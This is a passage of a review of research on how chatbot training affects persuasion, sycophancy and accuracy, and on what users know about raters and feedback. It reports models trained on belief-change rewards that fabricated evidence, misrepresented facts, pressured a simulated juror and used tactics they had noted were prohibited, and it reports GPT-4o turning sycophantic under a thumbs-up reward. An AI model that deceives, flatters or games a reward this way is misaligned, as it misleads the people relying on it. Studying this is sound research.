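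The first experiment also tested tone separately. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. Participants who read the friendly versions didn't differ significantly from the others in how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of half a point, since the margin of error on the effect of the verdict was about 0.3 points and the groups compared on tone were about as large as those compared on verdict.

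This is the clearest test of warmth with the content held fixed, and it supports the information view. But the researchers varied only friendliness, not praise or confidence, and participants were imagining someone else's dispute. A person upset about a real argument might respond more to a kind tone.

Outside an experiment, it is also hard to change a chatbot's tone without changing the content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers trained several models to write more warmly and empathetically. The warm models made more mistakes and were about 40% more likely to reinforce users' incorrect beliefs, especially when users expressed emotions. Training models to write in a colder style didn't make them less reliable. A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier may therefore change what it tells the driver about the charge, even if the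 friendly wording has no effect of its own.

### Praise and trust

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated agreement from praise in a live conversation. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. Half the participants talked to a chatbot that took their side, and half to one that kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the chatbot was either full of praise ("That's an excellent point!") or neutral and professional. All four versions used the same facts. The table shows how authentic participants found the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

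| Manner | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed less authentic when it both agreed with participants and praised them than when it did only one. A participant who got both complained that people tend not to take a "yes man" seriously. Another, whose chatbot had agreed neutrally, thought it agreed because the participant's points were good.

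In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, affirming replies also raised trust in the model's integrity by less when they were written in a friendly tone, although the margin of error around that difference nearly included zero. Both studies suggest that plain agreement may earn more trust than agreement with compliments, so flattery that users don't recognise could be more dangerous than the kind they complain about.

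Praise also gave Sun and Wang's participants a stronger sense of human contact, with an average rating of 4.10 compared with 3.56 for the neutral chatbot. The researchers estimated the effects on trust indirectly, from how the chatbot's behaviour changed participants' sense of authenticity and human contact, and how those ratings correlated with trust. Participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. More noticeable praise might have had a larger effect.

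Attitudes to self-driving cars didn't change significantly on average, but the agreeable chatbot could still have changed individual people's attitudes. The test averaged everyone's movement along a single scale, so if the chatbot had made supporters more supportive and sceptics more sceptical, the changes would have cancelled out.

Sun and Wang looked for this pattern in a separate analysis. Among participants who talked to the neutral, agreeable chatbot, 72.9% either didn't change their view or strengthened it, compared with 57.1% of those whose neutral chatbot gave both sides. They treat the result as exploratory. The agreeable chatbot also left out the arguments against the participant's view, so any real difference could come from the missing information.

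### Stance and agreeable manner in spoken conversation

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) measured opinion change more directly, using spoken conversations. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to take no particular position. They didn't tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

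Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" conversations moved opinions 0.96 points towards that position, and the "too far" conversations moved them 0.38 points the other way. Even the model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers then had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label a conversation as sycophantic if GPT-4o had agreed with the user or softened its disagreement so much that the user's view went unchallenged. Gemini applied this label to 98% of the conversations with no assigned position and 87% of the others. Sycophancy had almost no association with opinion change (−0.05 points), whatever the participant's starting view. But participants in sycophantic conversations enjoyed them more, felt that the AI was closer to their own views and found it more persuasive.

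This is consistent with arguments changing opinions and an agreeable manner changing how people feel about the conversation. The evidence for the effect of manner is weak, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's position but not its manner. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy. The estimate has a margin of error of about half a point, which is larger than the effect of the whole "too far" conversation. The sycophancy label also combines agreement with softened wording, so it doesn't measure manner alone.

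Participants rated the "too far" and "not far enough" conversations as about equally persuasive, although one moved opinions more than twice as far as the other. How persuasive people find a conversation can therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes their minds. This is a reason for caution about studies such as *Lost Before Translation*, in which readers rated the rewritten texts as more convincing.

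The transcripts suggest why the argument that feminism had not gone far enough did better. GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. It responded to 83% of opponents' stated reasons in the first group and only 24.5% in the second. These differences seem to support the information view, but the model also hedged more when it argued "too far", so the effects of evidence and confidence are hard to separate. Frantzi and colleagues add that good arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer, and that some participants may have given the answer they thought was socially acceptable.

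## What happens when models are trained to persuade

Most of the persuasion experiments so far used chatbots as their developers released them, so they can't show how much of the effect came from training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models specifically to persuade and measured how far they moved people's opinions. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), is the study of 19 models mentioned earlier. It compares the effect of training with the effects of a model's size, its instructions and its knowledge of the participant. The researchers also checked the models' claims and found that the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

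### The three experiments

The researchers recruited UK adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once.

The experiments followed the usual design, with ratings before and after and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants also explained their view in writing before talking with the model. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

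The positions were balanced between left and right and covered 707 political issues relevant to Britain, so the average result is less likely to depend on one unusually easy argument. The sample wasn't representative of the country, but weighting it by age, sex and education hardly changed the key results. When the researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

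### Size, instructions and personal details

| What changed | Change in persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade | +2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 |
| Reward modelling, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | +0.63 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) |
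| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues kept post-training the same while measuring the effect of model size, by fine-tuning ten open models of different sizes on the same 100,000 everyday conversations. Among these models, ten times as much pretraining computation increased persuasion by 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which developers post-train in different ways, the estimated increase was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A larger commercial model is therefore not reliably more persuasive than a smaller one.

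The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, and the effect of the next best was 1.37 points larger than that of simply telling the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Human canvassers may do better with these methods, because people may find an AI less empathetic. Chen and colleagues found in their later experiment that an instruction to use information doesn't help every model.

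Personal information made little difference, adding no more than one point in any version. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons. In others, they also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI to train the persuading model or the reward model. On these figures, a chatbot told why a driver opposed the city-centre charge and how the driver voted would be about half a point more persuasive than one told neither.

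### What the reward model did

Hackenburg and colleagues' most effective training method, reward modelling, didn't change the persuading model. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to read part of a conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They trained it on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, cut off at successive turns. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies to each message. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

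The reward model also learned to predict whether participants would give a message a thumbs up, what they would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument and empathy. These extra tasks helped stop it from fitting the quirks of its training data. But the researchers used its predictions of persuasion to choose replies.

Choosing among a model's replies can make an argument only so common, because the model has to produce the argument first. Suppose a model uses a certain argument in 1% of its replies. Even if a reply with the argument is chosen whenever at least one of 12 candidates contains it, the argument will appear in only about 11% of the chosen replies (1 − 0.99¹²). Reinforcement learning with the same scores doesn't have this limit and could make the argument far more common, as it made formatted lists almost universal in the sleep example.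 The researchers also regard their result as a lower bound because all the candidates for a given reply came from the same instruction.

Supervised fine-tuning did change the models. The researchers predicted each participant's final rating from their first rating, the issue and their background, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating exceeded the prediction by the most. They then trained two chat-tuned Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 of these conversations. The table shows how each method affected these models.

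| Method | Changes the persuading model? | Persuasion effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | No | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| SFT | Yes | +0.26 | +4.89 |

SFT may have failed to make models more persuasive because a conversation can beat the prediction when the participant is unusually open to changing their mind, even if the model didn't argue well. Imitating such a conversation teaches a model little about persuasion.

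Reward modelling raised the two models' average effect by about a third, from 7.3 points before training for persuasion. The small model appears to have gained more than the average. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025 preprint) put its effect at about 6 points before and 9 after, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need the largest model to get a persuasive chatbot, though the reward model that chose the replies in this study was a version of GPT-4o.

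Commercial models gained much less from reward modelling, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that picking the best one made little difference. That would fit the finding that post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference in persuasion between conditions to information. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion, and across all conditions, the expected number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects. But reward modelling added only 1.15 claims to the Llama conversations. If the link found across instructions also holds for reward modelling, which it may not, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain would then have to come from something else, such as more relevant claims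 or better wording, and the experiment can't show which.

### The cost in accuracy

GPT-4o identified 466,769 checkable claims in the models' messages, and a version of it with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). To test the method, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages. Their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

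Telling models to use information made them more persuasive but less accurate. The table shows the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models.

| Model | Told to use information | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when given the information instruction, and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model asked for that many facts may run out of well-supported ones.

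False claims could have helped these models persuade, or they could have been a by-product of making more claims. To find out, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information in some conversations. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication helps. Comparing conditions with the same total number of claims gives stronger evidence. Those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive in any of the experiments.

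Rewarding a model for persuasion can therefore reduce its accuracy even if true and false claims persuade about equally well, as the later study of expert persuaders suggests. In that case, the reward does not penalize factual errors.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. SFT made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among the chat-tuned models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell when the researchers pushed a given model towards persuasion, through its instructions or the choice of replies.

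To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone used every method at once, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among participants who initially opposed the position, it was 26.1 points. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%, which is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

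Even these figures may understate how misleading the conversations were. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the study, who warns that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. If a chatbot tells the driver how much traffic the charge would remove but doesn't mention its effect on shops, a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find no errors. This kind of selective truth did the most harm in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

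### Two versions of GPT-4o

Developers don't normally use reward modelling to make chatbots more persuasive, so the best evidence on ordinary post-training in this study comes from the two versions of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, when neither had help from the persuasion reward model. The gap was 3.5 points when the researchers included the conversations with reward modelling, which is more than the 3.2 points they predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

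The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions, so the difference in persuasion is well established, but its cause isn't. OpenAI made both models and hasn't published what it changed between them. The researchers treat the two as equal in size and different only in post-training, but GPT-4o's size is an estimate. Even if they are right, OpenAI could have changed the example answers, the raters' instructions, the reward model or several of these. To isolate the cause, an experiment would change one part of a single model's post-training and compare the results. The study also compared only two versions from one company, and a different pair might show the opposite.

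The newer version may have been better at following instructions. When told to use information, it increased its number of claims more than the older version did, and it also gained more persuasive power and lost more accuracy. Every model in the comparison was also told to persuade, so the results don't show that ordinary users of the March version changed their minds more. They also don't measure the effect of the sycophantic update that OpenAI released a month later and then withdrew.

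### Rewarding belief change alone

The *Science* study used the reward only to select replies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) shows what can happen when reinforcement learning trains the model itself to change a listener's beliefs, though the listener was another model. The experiment used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and another played a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to rely on a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify than in an open debate.

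In each game, the prosecutor sent three messages and the juror replied to each one with a probability of conviction. The reward was:

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f

- μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of conviction, 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.
- μ₃ is the probability after the third message.
- f is a score for writing in the required format.

If a stubborn juror moved from 0.1 to 0.8, the prosecutor earned 0.7 plus the small format bonus. The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor's evidence was real.

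The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on 100 others. After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, close to the maximum of 0.9. Without being told to, the models also invented more claims (more than six per game, up from about one), misrepresented real evidence more often, and put more pressure on the juror, for instance by urging it to update its belief.

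Models trained against the stubborn juror fabricated more often. Fabrication also carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on, in which they played an estate agent inviting a buyer to a viewing and a nutritionist advising a patient.

After adjusting for the strength of each case, Wei and colleagues then found that misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish honest tactics from the others, so training could favour whichever were easiest for the model to learn.

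In the *Science* study, by contrast, false claims gave no clear advantage with people. Simulated listeners may be easier to fool, and they also responded differently from people in a test involving requests for money. The juror in this experiment was a single model, Qwen3.5 35B, which also judged which tactics the prosecutor used. The experiment is good evidence that a model will learn to fabricate if training rewards it, but it doesn't show how well fabrication persuades people.

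To test whether the models could recognize invented evidence, the researchers asked them whether fabricated claims from different stages of training were true. Later versions accepted more of these claims than earlier versions did, and all versions made more mistakes when asked while playing the prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than deliberate deception. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, RLHF changed what models asserted much more than it changed their internal estimates of the truth.

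### Which changes reduced misleading tactics

Wei and colleagues tried to make models more persuasive without the misconduct. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable helped a little at first, and training it beforehand on honest examples helped more. Both effects weakened once reinforcement learning began to reward only belief change. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was prohibited and then used it anyway.

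Changing the reward worked better:

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f − 0.3m

Here m is how many of 11 kinds of misaligned tactic the judge found in the game. The list includes distortions, such as false information and misrepresentation, and coercion, such as threats and false claims of authority. After 200 steps with this penalty, the average m had fallen by 55 to 57%, or by 60 to 72% when the model had first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini.

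Most of the reduction was in coercion. Distortions, which include fabrication, also fell, but by less. This may be because the penalty counted kinds of tactic rather than individual lies. Suppose an honest case moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.5, for a reward of 0.4 before the format bonus. If an invented witness would raise the final probability to 0.9, the reward is 0.8 minus the penalty of 0.3, or 0.5, so the model still gets a higher reward by lying. A second invented witness adds nothing to the penalty. A penalty for each false claim might work better, but the researchers didn't report testing one.

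Models trained with the penalty were also less persuasive than models trained on belief change alone. They still became more persuasive than they were at the start, by about 26 to 27% without the honest examples and 31 to 48% with those from GPT-5.4 mini. Combining the penalty, the examples and guidance on tactics gave the small models a balance of persuasion and misconduct similar to GPT-5.5's.

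The researchers also trained the models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

### Persuading without false statements

Training for persuasion doesn't have to involve lying. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

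Suppose the driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the city-centre charge would work and will support it if the chance reaches 50%. A campaign commissions a trial that always gives a favourable result if the charge would work, and gives one three times in seven if it wouldn't. The driver knows these odds. A favourable result raises the driver's estimate to 50%, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5. The trial gives a favourable result 60% of the time, so without saying anything false, the campaign has a 60% chance of winning the driver's support for a charge that has a 30% chance of working.

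Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another model about claims from online debates. Over three rounds, its average effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 on a seven-point scale. The trained model also did better against two listeners that weren't used in training. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before this training, the model moved one of these listeners by 0.80 points and the other by 1.34.

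As a check, 45 people read transcripts and judged whether one of the simulated listeners had changed its mind reasonably. The results suggested that it had, but the model wasn't trying to persuade the reviewers themselves, so the check doesn't show that it would persuade people as much as it persuaded the simulated listeners.

### Approval is a different reward

Training for persuasion rewards an answer for moving someone's opinion in a chosen direction, whereas ordinary preference training rewards an answer that someone likes better than another. Whether the two kinds of training have the same effect depends on the question.

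Rewarding a model for persuading people and rewarding it for winning their approval can be the same thing when a person is judging whether an answer is correct, as in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. A convincing false answer then scores as well as a true one under either reward.

On political opinions, rewarding persuasion and rewarding approval can favour opposite responses. An argument for the charge might irritate the driver, who would rather hear that it is unfair, and still move the rating from 20 to 30. That argument would earn a reward for persuasion but perhaps not for approval.

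Experiments on persuasion training therefore can't show how persuasive a chatbot becomes when it is trained for approval. They do show that training a model on a score learned from people's reactions can make its replies more persuasive, and that accuracy can fall if the score ignores it. They also show that a chatbot can persuade people without either kind of reward. The chat-tuned Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points after only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. However, these models were told to persuade, and their example conversations came from ChatGPT, so they may have picked up some of the habits that ChatGPT got from preference training.

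Researchers could directly measure how training on raters' approval affects persuasion by training one copy of a model on raters' preferences and another on how much it changes people's opinions. They would give both copies the same instructions and compare each with the original model in conversations with people. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o comes closest to part of this test, because both went through a developer's ordinary post-training. The newer version was more persuasive, but outsiders can't tell whether a change in what raters rewarded was the reason.

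## What users know about how chatbots are trained

Outsiders can't see exactly what a company's raters rewarded, but anyone can learn that raters exist and that their choices shape how a chatbot sounds. A user who knows this has a reason to trust a confident tone less, though they may not act on it. Researchers have mostly studied how people think a chatbot finds its answers, rather than what they know about raters.

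Almost all US adults have now heard of AI, but people can hear about AI without learning how chatbots work. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 48% a little and 3% nothing. Just after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the figures were 26%, 59% and 15%. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, the most common answer was chatbots, which 29% named.

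### What happens when someone asks a question

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. The institute reported on their attitudes to AI and released the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra used the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) to study what respondents understood about AI.

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew what they do when they respond.

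| What the AI is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Only 28% chose the right answer, little better than the 25% expected if people had picked at random from the four options. Their choices weren't random, though, because 45% picked the database answer. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people couldn't answer "don't know". Some of those who picked the database answer may have had no view and chosen whatever sounded most like a computer.

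Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means the AI is making things up (49% against 52%). These gaps are too small to show that users know less, because the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and would be nearly six points for the roughly 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes. But the figures suggest that people learn little about how a chatbot works by using one.

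The database answer is partly right for chatbots that search the web, but the model still writes the reply instead of retrieving an exact answer. Mishra suspects that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database trust them too much, although the survey results he reports don't test this. The belief could also hide the role of style, because a driver who thinks the chatbot looked up the effect of a city-centre charge has no reason to ask why the answer is worded so confidently.

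### How AI learns to write

The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Mishra counts only the first answer in the table as correct, so 61% of respondents got the question wrong.

| Answer | Share who chose it | Closest part of real training |
|---|---|---|
| The AI read huge amounts of text | 39% | Pretraining |
| Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% | Written guidelines for the assistant's behaviour |
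| People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | Supervised fine-tuning |

The three shares add up to 95%, so the other 5% either chose another option or didn't answer.

The third answer is partly right, because people used to write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. "Millions" is too many for the early projects, but someone who had read about workers paid to write example answers could reasonably have chosen this option and would be scored as uninformed.

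The second answer is further from the truth, because nobody programs a chatbot's grammar. But developers do use written guidelines in training.

The "correct" answer covers only pretraining. It explains how a model learns to produce sentences, but not why the model responds to a question about sleep with a formatted list. People could get this question right without knowing that post-training exists, and those who did know about RLHF had no option that mentioned people comparing answers.

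This also makes differences between groups hard to interpret. College graduates, frequent AI users and the youngest adults were more likely to choose the first answer, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. The first three groups may understand training better, or they may just have heard more often that AI learns by reading the internet.

Some of the 23% may have imagined that the chatbot picks from a huge store of typed answers, so the figure doesn't measure how many people know about supervised fine-tuning either. The dataset is public, so researchers could check how many of the 23% also chose the database or the script in the earlier question.

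Researchers could test knowledge better by letting people choose several answers and asking about each stage of training separately. They could ask whether companies pay people to compare two chatbot responses, and what the companies do with the choices. They could also ask why chatbots so often agree with users or use bullet points, since someone might know that raters exist without connecting them to either tendency.

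### Folk theories

Researchers call people's informal explanations of chatbots folk theories or mental models. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's ideas about what chatbots know, how they work, what they are like and what to expect from them. Participants based their theories on terms such as "machine learning", their own experience with chatbots and comparisons with familiar objects. These theories shaped how they used chatbots.

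None of these is a good way to find out that people rate chatbots' answers during training. The term "machine learning" suggests a machine that learns by itself, and using a chatbot shows its style but not where the style came from.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 and had them draw how the system worked. Four treated it as a kind of magic that turns a message into an answer. Eight pictured a search engine that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six understood that a trained model generates the answer word by word, and all six had technical backgrounds. The sample is tiny, but the results agree with the later survey's finding that many people think of a chatbot as a way to look things up.

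The Center for News, Technology and Innovation's *Where Information Comes From* found similar ideas among people in the United States and India who follow the news and use a chatbot at least once a week. They had no clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does, so they said that it "thinks" or "reads". Sometimes this was only shorthand, but many assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer must match them.

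Some of the people CNTI interviewed took the links in chatbot answers as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One American reasoned that there was no need to check an answer because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library". CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and doesn't estimate how common these views are.

Interviewees mostly checked an answer when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the answer contradicted what they already thought. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user's beliefs. Users who check answers mainly when they disagree with them would be least likely to check these, which could make sycophancy harder to notice. Many interviewees remembered getting wrong or unhelpful answers, but this hadn't put them off using chatbots.

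Interviewees mostly asked where the information came from. One wondered how much of an answer came from Fox News and how much from CNN. This may partly reflect the researchers' interests, since CNTI was studying news and Zhang and colleagues were studying privacy. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), which identified four mental models in 21 interviews, also looked at how users' understanding affects their privacy decisions. If researchers asked users why chatbots write as they do, they might find that people have theories about that too.

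### What users think their ratings do

Eight of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT used their input to judge whether they were satisfied. Some of them believed it would learn to give more answers like the highly rated ones, which is roughly what RLHF does.

Others thought the system kept its old answers and reused a popular one when someone asked a similar question. One participant imagined human reviewers who marked past answers as good or bad and decided which the system could reuse. RLHF instead changes how the chatbot writes in general. If people rate reassuring answers about sleep highly, the chatbot may also become more reassuring about a driver's objections to the charge.

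The two kinds of understanding rarely went together. Of the eight people who thought their input measured satisfaction, only one also understood that the model writes word by word. Four thought of it as a search engine and two as magic. The 28% who knew about word prediction in the Searchlight survey therefore can't serve as an estimate of the share who know that ratings shape a chatbot's answers, because people may know one of these facts without the other.

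Ten participants thought their messages became training data. Two of them believed their messages trained a personal version of ChatGPT. One had noticed that the answers got better during a conversation, which can happen without any training because the model takes the earlier messages into account.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), the largest study of the feedback buttons, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. People who had given no feedback most often said they didn't know they could.

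The researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they had done so. The most important motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by giving feedback on a particular use, reporting a technical problem and suggesting a feature. Few wrote mainly to raise a social or ethical concern. Only 11% had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and nearly half had no opinion on whether the company had addressed their reasons for writing.

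These people saw feedback as a way to make ChatGPT work better, but the researchers asked them why they gave it, not what they thought OpenAI did with it. They also knew more about AI than most people. The researchers recruited some of them from AI forums, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT.

Feedback can improve a model, as users hoped. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other comparison data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 hallucinate less than GPT-3.5. But OpenAI said that a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. A thumbs-up for an accurate answer looks the same in the data as one for a flattering answer, unless the user adds a comment. Users may not realise that they are rating tone as well as accuracy.

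About 78% of respondents were confident that they could judge the performance or effects of systems like ChatGPT. However, Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that such confidence offers little protection.

### Three videos about the same technology

How others describe chatbots also affects what people believe about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines that predict words, another as tools for everyday tasks, and the third as companions that can connect with people.

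Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. Most viewers still doubted that a model has feelings, even though the narrator had compared it to a close friend who "truly cares about you".

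The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so viewers also drew conclusions of their own, though some may have repeated what the video told them. The effect appeared again nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people.

People who watched the machine video, which explained how a model predicts words, credited the models with about as many mental capacities as people who watched no video. They also felt more positive about the models (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). The explanation seems to have made the models more familiar to them.

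In the second experiment, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. They gave the same answer as the system about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The groups differed only when the system's reply contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

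The video scripts largely leave out the training that shapes a chatbot's style. The machine video explains next-word prediction, which is how a base model works, in some detail with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", but it doesn't mention raters or rewards. Only the companion video mentions human feedback, and it claims that feedback helps the model learn to show empathy and compassion. A more accurate video would explain that models learn to write caring replies partly because people prefer them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a plain account of RLHF.

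### Knowledge of preference training

No published survey appears to have asked the public directly about raters, reward models or preference training, though one of the many surveys about AI may include such a question. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a large project that has tracked how Americans use and understand AI in three rounds between October 2024 and August 2026.

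*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) teaches people how chatbots are trained by having them play the part of a model in training. In the RLHF stage, participants have to choose whichever answer a reward model ranks higher. The researchers expected participants might notice that persuasive or personalised answers tended to rank higher. Because the exercise teaches people about RLHF, it doesn't measure how many already knew about it.

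### What developers tell users

Developers publish documents describing how they want their chatbots to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also explains how training changed the chatbot's tone. Users could learn a lot from these documents, but they would have to look for them. The documents also don't specify how much of a chatbot's character came from raters.

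The feedback buttons reach far more people. OpenAI at first also invited longer comments, and in December 2022 it ran a competition for reports of risks and harms, with prizes of $500 in credits. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that feedback has since narrowed to quick, individual ratings. By May 2024, ChatGPT could also show users two answers to choose between. Even Lodoen and Orchard could only presume that OpenAI trains on these choices, and ordinary users are unlikely to know more.

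Users who find a chatbot's privacy settings can learn from them that their conversations may be used in training, but not how training affects the tone of the answers. In 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations for training by default, and 14 of the 19 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed hadn't heard that they could opt out. Most of them could find the opt-out setting, but using it also turned off their chat history. They could opt out and keep their history by filling in a separate form, but OpenAI linked to it from a help article and none of them found it on their own. OpenAI has since replaced the form with a privacy portal.

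A few of the American interviewees told CNTI they wanted developers to explain more about how chatbots work and how to get good answers from them. A short note beside the thumbs-up button might explain how training shapes style better than another long document, because people would see it just before rating an answer.

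## Do labels and warnings weaken persuasion?

A notice can tell users that a text comes from an AI, that someone has instructed the AI to change their minds, or that chatbots tend to flatter people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. One hope behind such rules is that people who know this will be more careful about what they read. In recent experiments, telling people that a text came from an AI had almost no effect on how much it persuaded them, but telling them that the AI had been instructed to persuade them reduced the effect considerably.

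### The persuasion knowledge model

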